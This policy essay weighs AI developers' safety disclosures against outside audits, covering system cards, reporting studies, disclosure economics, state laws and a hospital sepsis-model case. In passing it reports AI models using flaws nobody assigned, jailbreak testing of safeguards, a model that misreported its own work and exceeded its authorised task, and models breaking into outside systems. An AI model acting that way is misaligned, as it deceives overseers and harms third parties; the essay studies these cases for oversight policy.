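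The conclusion also depends on judgements about earlier models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 made modest gains over Mythos 5 on automated tests but still had significant weaknesses. It called the CB-2 finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A reader who disagrees with that judgement has reason to doubt the later ones too.

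Anthropic applies the same method to its cheaper models. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not reach CB-2 because Opus 5.5, which is more capable on most tests, does not reach it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also use arguments from comparison. The method saves a lot of expensive testing, and it is reasonable to expect a weaker model to be less dangerous. But if the experts missed an ability in the reference model, the mistake can carry over to every model that Anthropic compares with it.

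A model that is weaker overall can be better at a particular task. Claude Haiku 5.5 is Anthropic's small, fast model, and in one part of one test it predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Mythos 5.1 did. Anthropic reported this result and explained that it did not change the conclusion, because Haiku struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

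On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. Later, but before the release, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met that level and said that only a group of testers would initially get its most advanced cyber capabilities.

A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Hardened systems are ones whose makers have added extra defences. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

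OpenAI tested this with public benchmarks, private benchmarks and expert-led trials. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI warns that Astra's memory of known flaws may have inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled another from 2024 and used that one to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On that set, Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find.

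The expert-led trials come closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a widely used browser's protections. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the defences in the public release, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate trial, Astra gained extra privileges on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

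An outside company, Irregular, also tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category.

Irregular's results support the claim that Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, but they do not confirm that it can defeat hardened systems, which both conditions for the Critical level require. This may be because Irregular chose harder targets or gave Astra less time, but readers can't tell, because OpenAI does not name the browser or operating system in its own trials. Success against two products also may not count as success against "many" systems.

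This matters less than it might seem, because OpenAI's finding led it to tighten its safeguards. A developer that overstates the danger might get some publicity for having a powerful model, but it also takes on extra costs and restrictions. It is more important to verify that the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI reports that four private organisations tried to find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Unlike ordinary users, the testers could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI set the criteria, and its account of the testing omits the organisations' names and how long they had. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, and the company then added protections against them.

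| | Claude Opus 5.5: CB-1 assumed, CB-2 not reached | GPT-6 Astra: Critical cyber level reached |
|---|---|---|
| What a reader can check | Whether the stated weaknesses fit the wording of CB-2, and whether the reasoning matches that for earlier models | Whether the scores and trials fit the definition of Critical, and how Astra compares with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What the developer withholds | Parts of the August 2026 Risk Report, which Anthropic published in redacted form | Product names, detailed configurations, the workings of the attacks and the full safeguards report |
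| Whether an outsider confirmed it | In its summary, Anthropic cites METR's tests on AI research ability, but no outside body on weapons | Irregular confirmed a large improvement, but saw no success against fully hardened targets |

Ordinary customers can't settle these questions by testing the models themselves, because the safeguards against criminal use also prevent customers from measuring what the models can do. With standard access, Astra completes only 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for approved security workers, it completes 92%.

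### What studies of the documents found

The most detailed study of how developers report such tests is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). It compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under STREAM, reports should state, for example, how many questions a test has, how human experts scored on it, and how hard the testers worked to bring out the model's abilities.

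For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then met to settle disagreements and, before finishing, invited the companies to object. The researchers acknowledge that the process still involved judgement. McCaslin was also the lead author of the standard.

Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what result would have disproved the developer's conclusion. The reporting on individual tests met fewer criteria than these combined figures suggest. For its best-documented test, the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Opus 4 report 11 of 23. The o3 report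 met 11 of 20 for one test but 8 of 22 for another.

Small omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the others. The comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Even so, the original chart showed readers that Gemini was improving, but not that it might already match experts.

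OpenAI's o3 report shows how a test's format can hide a difference between two models. OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models with the harder format it recommends, in which a model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Anyone who relied on the o3 report would have missed this real improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the report.

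Reporting has improved on this point. For Astra, OpenAI used SecureBio's recommended format and gave the experts' scores. SecureBio also ran the test on a pre-release version and got 57.8%, excluding questions the model refused, while OpenAI reported 55.78%. The scoring methods differ slightly, but the results are close enough to give readers more confidence in the number.

The STREAM study covers companies that were already among the most open, and all three reports came out before the standard did. It leaves out expert red teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, so it can't show how well developers report the kind of evidence that decided the CB-2 question for Opus 5.5.

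A broader analysis by Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covered 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model cards on the platform Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. Mahule rated how well the evidence supported each claim on a three-point scale:

| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
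|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The share of well-supported claims could plausibly lie between 33.5% and 42.8%, given the sample size. An unsubstantiated claim may still be true, since the rating concerns the evidence a reader can find. The results also don't translate directly to the Opus 5.5 or Astra card, because Hugging Face hosts models from many small developers, who may have little time for documentation, and the HELM reports come from outside evaluators. But safety claims had the weakest support, which is a bad sign for readers because mistakes in those claims can do the most harm.

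The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, scores companies on how much information they publish about such things as their data, their models and how people use them. The researchers do not rerun the companies' dangerous-capability tests, so a high score does not show that the published results are right.

### Missing, thin and changing cards

When Reed and colleagues chose three reports to compare, some other companies had released no report for their flagship model, and others had written too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison. SB 53 now requires a report, but a short summary can satisfy the law.

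The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google gave only a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro and withheld the results of many of them. Samadi points out that Google spread its case over three documents: a short model card, a longer report on severe risks and a supplement on methods. Together they make a more serious case than the card alone. Both points can be fair, because a customer who finds only the model card will learn that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of Google's critical levels, but not how Google defined or tested them.

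Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also described several tests without giving the results, even though it was about 150 pages long by thezvi's count.

Developers sometimes test a model less because they expect it to be less dangerous. Anthropic used only automated tests to evaluate Haiku 5.5 for CB-1, without the human experts or participants it uses for its leading models. It explained that Haiku was not at the frontier, and it applied the CB-1 safeguards anyway. This reasoning is sensible as long as Haiku is in fact less capable than the leading models. A customer who sees the same label on Haiku and Opus should still know that Anthropic examined Haiku less closely.

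Cards can also change after customers have read them. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September. On 9 September it added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not make the model reliable in all settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test, which it had set up wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 also corrects an earlier misstatement about which part of a public puzzle benchmark the company had used in training. Both companies list their changes, which is good practice. But a bank that downloaded the Astra card on release day and filed it with its impact assessment would have an outdated copy within a week.

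### When secrecy is justified

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. OpenAI withheld the details of Astra's attacks because the affected software might not have been fixed yet, and it reported the flaws to the maintainers. It also withheld three detailed scenarios for biological attacks, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, but showed them to selected outsiders for comment.

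Under STREAM, a developer can leave out a detail for security reasons and still meet the requirement if a third party attests to it. Reed and colleagues also suggest that developers publish one sample question from a secret test, with the dangerous parts removed, so readers can see whether the test involves recalling facts or planning an experiment. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 gave no such example from its private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, so readers could not tell which of these skills the questions tested.

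But secrecy explains only some of the gaps. An attacker would learn little from how many times a developer ran a test, how human experts scored, or what result would have changed the developer's mind. When a card lacks these details, a software company choosing a model for its loan agent can reasonably ask the developer for them.

The software company has a harder problem when secrecy is justified. It can read that Astra broke into a hardened operating system, but it can't judge how well defended that system was. It also can't tell whether the pages missing from a safeguards report contain only information that would help attackers, or also a weakness that would embarrass the developer. Only someone who reads those pages can find out, and the developer decides who may read them unless the law gives someone else access.

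## When could disclosure be enough on its own?

A software company that finds gaps in a system card can buy a different model. If enough customers did so, developers would have a commercial reason to fill the gaps, even without outside inspection. People who favour disclosure rely partly on this pressure from buyers. They also doubt that current outside reviewers would assess risks better than developers do.

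### Who prefers disclosure, and why

The working group behind Colorado's 2026 act recommended it unanimously (Lieberman, 2026, *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act*). Large technology firms, civil liberties campaigners and a disability coalition spent six months on the rules, according to TSS Colorado's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored both of the state's AI acts, called the new one a bill "that nobody's thrilled with but that everyone can live with".

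A modest duty that companies carry out may protect more people than a strict one they manage to postpone. The 2024 act required more of developers, but technology companies and school districts said it was too burdensome, and no bank appears to have received a document because of it.

One witness at the bill's first hearing, Michelle Daily, had applied for scientific-writing jobs at 60 without getting an interview. A career coach later told her that AI programs were rejecting her because she had too much experience and the wrong range of degrees. Daily told senators that the bill was "not ideal" but would have made a difference in her case, because she could have asked for a human to review the decision. Human review suits this kind of harm, which the injured person can notice and an employer can reverse. It would help much less if an AI agent had broken into a company's network.

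The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that a late amendment removed the bill's requirement for outside audits. The legislature also cut the fine for "catastrophic" incidents from $10 million to $1 million, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

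BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability* (2024) makes the industry's case most fully. It argues that a developer's own staff may already have the technical expertise and product knowledge needed for a thorough assessment. But BSA also told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that sellers of general-purpose AI may have limited insight into how their customers use it. In the loan example, the laboratory doesn't know how many of the bank's applicants work part-time, and the bank doesn't know how the laboratory trained the model. If they share what they know, together they may understand the agent better than a tester who comes in for a few weeks.

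BSA also thinks AI auditing is too immature for a law to require it. US financial auditors must register with a public board that sets standards, inspects their work and disciplines them, but AI auditors have no equivalent board. BSA had already warned NTIA that a company could choose its own auditor, method and scope, which makes the audit less reliable. Few people can assess complex AI systems, so a mandate could cause long delays. An audit may also require a developer to hand over customers' personal data to a firm with weaker security. Small developers would find the cost of an audit hardest to bear.

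BSA's policy chief, Aaron Cooper, said that "in order to audit something, you need to have a standard" (Ng 2024, *BSA Calls for Congress To Follow Globally Interoperable Standards When Developing Legislation*). Cooper proposed impact assessments instead, which companies can do now. Access Partnership's *Impact Assessments*, a paper produced with the personnel software company Workday, makes the same complaint, that the quality of AI audits "can vary wildly".

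These are real weaknesses, but the lack of standards affects developers' own assessments too. If nobody agrees on what counts as a good test, the bank can't tell whether the software company ran one. Some outside checks also don't need an agreed standard. If a tester gets past a model's safeguards, the developer learns something useful even if no standards body has approved the method.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, accept that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the developers. They attribute this to the absence of any system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. On this view, waiting for the auditing profession to mature before requiring audits could take a very long time. An earlier version of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement for four years to give the profession time to grow.

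The cost argument needs better numbers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA, a technology trade group, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so legislators can't use it to determine what an audit requirement would cost.

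*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers report risks to government but keep the same details from competitors. A developer could tell only some agencies about a dangerous capability, and reports to other developers could omit the reporting developer's name. This would ease the problem of secrecy, since an official could read the pages that OpenAI left out of the Astra card. However, the paper does not claim that better reporting makes outside tests unnecessary.

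Support for disclosure alone has weakened among the leading developers. In September 2026 a senior OpenAI executive endorsed a plan to require third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a "growing chorus" of policymakers, industry leaders and advocates who want independent assessment.

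### The model that OpenAI held back

That same month, OpenAI provided the best recent evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

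The model had improved in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. OpenAI decided that this did not make up for the failures and cancelled the launch, although it had strong commercial reasons to proceed and no regulator had ordered it to stop. This case is evidence against the assumption that commercial interests always override internal testers' concerns.

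But these failures also made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product. A bank doesn't want a loan agent that exceeds its permissions and then gives a false account of its work, so OpenAI's commercial interest and the public's safety were largely aligned. They can diverge when a model is able to help make a biological weapon, because that ability wouldn't make the product worse for a bank.

OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Its agents had taken part in the Hugging Face breach that summer, and another of its models had got into an Australian health database. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the published accounts don't identify them, so outsiders can't compare the results with those of models that OpenAI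 did release. The decision shows that internal review can work, but we can't tell from one cancelled launch how often it misses something.

### Why sellers might disclose without a law

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, buyers can force sellers to reveal even unflattering facts about their products. Economists call this the unravelling result.

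Suppose every loan agent has a safety score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Each developer knows its agent's score and can either prove it to buyers or say nothing, but it can't lie. Buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect.

If every developer stayed silent, buyers would expect the average score of 0.5. Every developer whose agent scored above 0.5 would then gain by proving its score. Once they had all done so, buyers would know that the silent developers scored between 0 and 0.5, and would expect 0.25. Developers above 0.25 would then disclose too, and the expected score for silent developers would keep halving until only the worst developer had no reason to disclose.

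If AI markets worked like this, there would hardly be a need for a law requiring disclosure, and an inspector would find nothing that developers had not already told buyers. But the result depends on buyers being certain that the developer has the evidence.

### When a developer may have nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would change their company's price without harming its business. His explanation was that investors can't be sure the manager has any information. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors can't distinguish them from managers who have nothing to disclose.

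In the loan example, let *p* be the probability that a developer has tested its agent and knows the score. Buyers can't see whether it has. A developer that tested will disclose a score above some threshold *t* and keep quiet about one below it. At the threshold it gains nothing either way, so *t* must equal the score that buyers expect from a silent developer:

t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

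The bottom of the fraction is the share of developers that are silent. Some never tested, and their agents score 0.5 on average. The others tested and got less than *t*, so theirs average *t*/2. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Probability that a developer tested | Threshold for disclosure | Silent because they never tested, per 1,000 developers | Silent because they hid a bad result, per 1,000 developers |
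|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 500 | 207 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 100 | 216 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 | 90 |

When half of developers test, a developer that tested gains by staying silent if its agent scored below 0.41. Buyers can't tell developers that hid a result from those that never tested, so they pay each of the 707 silent developers 0.41. On average, the agents of developers that never tested are worth 0.5, while the agents of those that hid a result are worth only about 0.21.

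More testing reduces concealment only slowly. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the threshold, but slightly more developers hide a bad result, because many more of them have a result to hide. As *p* approaches 1, the threshold falls towards zero and the unravelling result holds again.

The example also shows how weak the incentive to test is under a law that covers only known risks, such as Colorado's 2026 act. Suppose such a law worked perfectly and every developer disclosed every result it had. Buyers would then correctly infer that a silent developer hadn't tested, and would pay 0.5 for its product. A developer that did test would also receive 0.5 on average, since its score could come out high or low, but it would have paid for the tests. On price alone, it would do better not to test. Real developers have other reasons to test, such as fixing faults before customers find them, but requiring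 them to disclose known risks still works much better if they must also test for risks.

A law could also require developers to state which tests they had run, even if they kept the results secret. Silence about the outcome of a known test would then look suspicious, as in the unravelling result. Colorado's 2024 act required developers to explain how they had tested a system before selling it, but the documentation list in the 2026 act does not include this.

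### How people read silence

Both models assume that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game. Senders chose whether to disclose private information, and receivers had to act on what they were told or not told. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average those expectations were accurate.

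A hypothetical example, separate from the experiment's results, shows how this mistake can mislead receivers. A sender is given a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can reveal it or stay silent. The sender earns more when the receiver guesses high. A fully sceptical receiver would guess 1 after silence, because anyone with a higher number would have revealed it. Suppose receivers instead guess 2.5 after silence. Senders with 3, 4 or 5 then reveal their numbers, while those with 1 or 2 stay silent. The unrevealed numbers average 1.5, so receivers guess one point too high on average.

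A bank's purchasing staff and lawyers may be more suspicious than people playing a game. But the finding about feedback is worrying for AI, because a bank may choose a credit agent only once every few years and may never learn what the developer left out. It therefore gets few chances to become more sceptical.

An article on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose something. A fixed reporting form would help, because an empty box is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a 124-page system card. The STREAM standard's list of criteria partly serves this purpose for biological and chemical tests.

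### The conditions, applied to AI

Disclosure can be enough only if developers have looked for the risk and buyers know that they have. Buyers must also be able to catch a false claim, understand claims as the developer meant them, and treat silence as bad news. Disclosure must cost the developer little. The economic models also implicitly assume that the harm matters to the buyer. If it falls on somebody else, even a perfectly informed buyer may go ahead.

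| Condition | The agent misreads payslips | The underlying model can break into networks |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has looked, and buyers know it | Likely for common payslips, less so for unusual ones | Leading laboratories test for this, but a low score may understate the ability |
| Buyers can catch a false claim | Yes, by recalculating some incomes | Rarely, because the safeguards also block customers' own tests |
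| Both sides understand the claim alike | Mostly, since an error rate is a familiar measure | Often not, since each developer writes its own danger thresholds |
| Buyers treat silence as bad news | A careful bank would ask | A bank may not know there is anything to ask about |
| Disclosure costs the developer little | Yes, apart from trade secrets | No, because details can help attackers |
| The harm matters to the buyer | Partly, since the bank also loses money on bad loans | Only slightly, if the victim is a stranger |

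Disclosure nearly meets these conditions for the payslips. A bank that can test the agent on old applications needs an outside evaluator less, although many deployers will lack the staff or data to run such tests. For network attacks, disclosure falls well short of most of the conditions.

The assumption that developers know their own systems best is also weaker than it looks. Freedman and Hadfield point out that Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Anthropic discovered the break-ins only months later, when OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted it to search its records. Nobody had looked at the evidence in those records in the right way before then, so an honest disclosure written before the search would have left the break-ins out.

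BSA's own example is evidence against relying on disclosure alone to catch false claims. BSA notes that the law generally doesn't require independent cybersecurity audits, but that customers may ask suppliers for them as assurance that their data is safe. Customer demand for audits has therefore made suppliers' security claims credible without a general mandate. AI developers could also bring in independent reviewers voluntarily. That would be a good argument against legally requiring independent review, but not for doing without it.

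### What liability can repair

A supporter of disclosure can answer that the law need not leave all this to buyers. Under a "reasonably foreseeable" standard, a developer can't defend itself by saying it never tested. If careless ignorance carries the same liability as concealment, more developers will test and *p* will rise. At *p* = 0.9, about two-thirds of silent developers are hiding something, compared with less than a third at *p* = 0.5, so a buyer has better grounds to distrust silence. Liability also gives developers a reason to care about people who aren't their customers.

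This reply is right, but it works better against false statements than against omissions. When a developer makes a false statement, it leaves a document that a court can compare with later events. Dye (2013) analysed companies that have a legal duty to disclose and pay a penalty if they are caught withholding information. These companies still weigh the costs and benefits of complying, including the size of the damages and the chance that anyone will find out.

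In the simplest model, a company that cares only about money withholds a fault if G > q × D, where G is what it gains by keeping quiet, q is the chance of detection and D is what it has to pay if caught. If q is 10%, the expected fine for one violation is $2,000 under Colorado's maximum of $20,000, $100,000 under California's $1 million, and €1.5 million under the EU's €15 million, or more in the EU for a company with a large turnover. Repeated violations, lawsuits and lost customers could add substantially to each figure. But a single large contract could easily be worth more than the expected fine in Colorado.

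Legislators have also reduced the liability that this reply depends on. Colorado removed the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" from its list of what developers must tell deployers. Lieberman notes that the state's 2026 act divides fault proportionally in discrimination cases, without joint and several liability. An applicant who wins can therefore collect only the bank's share of the damages from the bank, and must pursue the developer separately for the rest. SB 53 does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, summed this up as "No liability". Victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but that helps only if the developer can pay. Once potential damages far exceed a developer's assets, the prospect of even larger damages adds little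 deterrence.

To decide what a reasonable developer would have found, a court also needs to know what competent testers find. For the loan agent, an expert witness could run a few hundred part-time payslips through the software and count the mistakes. To test whether a model can attack networks, the expert would need the model with its safeguards turned off and some agreement on which tests a careful developer runs. If the only people who have run such tests work for developers, the court has to take its standard of care from the companies it is judging.

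## Can deployers check and use what they are told?

Hospitals have bought prediction software for years, and researchers have tested some of it after the sale. Their results show whether hospitals notice when a developer's accuracy figure doesn't hold for their own patients, and how they respond.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the risk is high. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters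 at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic's information sheet for hospitals reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing would result in an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, the results were:

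| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors were already treating most of the 843 sepsis patients it caught, and only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would therefore have had to follow up about 38 flagged hospital stays for each patient who might have been treated sooner because of the alert.

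In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained the gap between the two AUC figures. Epic had counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model could do well in Epic's test by flagging sepsis that a doctor had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in.

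Singh thought Epic had answered a question of little use to a hospital, though he did not accuse it of getting its analysis wrong. An auditor who only rechecked Epic's calculation might have confirmed it, and hospitals would still have bought a tool that mostly told doctors what they already suspected. To catch the problem, someone had to question how sepsis and its onset were defined, then rerun the test with better definitions.

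The Michigan researchers could test Epic's sepsis model without its code because they had the model's scores and the patients' records, as any hospital using the model would. But according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, they described their study as the first independent validation of the tool, and it came out three years after the tool's release. They blamed "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents" for figures that may not match real use.

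### What followed

Later tests found similar problems at some hospitals besides Michigan, but not at all of them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model's first version. The lowest is worse than guessing, and the highest matches the top of Epic's range. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which also found that accuracy varied between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

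In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which it trains on each hospital's own data. It also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis based on signs of organ damage. Epic said in a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. The definition came out in 2016, after the period that Epic's data covered but two years before Epic released the first model, so hospitals could have asked for a retest before they bought it.

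The new version is better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the test supported the developer's figures. The researchers cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic as their source for those figures, although 731 hospitals were using the model.

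The results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The hospitals were already using the alerts, which may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect from the alerts less likely. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores at that point. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

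Even so, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have had good reasons, since it reached an AUC of up to 0.84 at the four health systems in the 2026 test, and switching takes staff time. Others may never have measured how the model performed on their own patients. Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues, write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them internally.

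### The federal disclosure rule for health software

In January 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the US government office that certifies health-record software, finalised a rule intended to help hospitals choose better models. The rule is known as HTI-1, after its subject (health data, technology and interoperability). According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

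HTI-1 gave hospitals roughly the kind of information that Colorado's documentation duty will give banks. By the end of 2024, developers had to supply facts, called source attributes, about the predictive tools in their certified software. The source attributes listed in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) include who developed and funded the tool, its output, its intended use, the uses outside its scope, and descriptions of its training and test data. Users had to be able to open a plain-language version from inside the software. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

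ONC estimated that hospitals given this information would choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask developers and their own managers to "show me the source attributes!"

At the end of 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the duty, writing that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened a source attribute (Federal Register, 2025). It also knew of no hospital that had dropped a poor algorithm, or tested one on local data, because of the rule. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable. Developers had also complained that the rule covered them but not technology companies that sold similar tools outside certified software. President Trump had by then revoked the executive orders on AI and racial equity that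 ONC had cited in support of HTI-1. ONC said that dropping the duty would comply with his order to remove barriers to AI.

The evidence that few people use source attributes is weaker than it seems. Hospitals don't normally publish which help pages their staff open, so there would be little public evidence of use even if many people had read the attributes. The attributes had also been available for less than a year. ONC based its claim that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them on a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the developers who had to write them. A survey of hospitals would have been better evidence.

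The claim is still plausible. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert won't stop to read about training data. The people who could use that information are the analysts who decide whether to buy a model and when it should sound an alert, and many hospitals may not employ any. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that hospitals' own trade group, the American Hospital Association, asked ONC to leave the decision-support requirements as they were.

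ONC went ahead in a final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that ONC kept many other requirements it had planned to abolish, but removed the source attributes and the risk-management duty. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, so developers must comply with HTI-1 until then.

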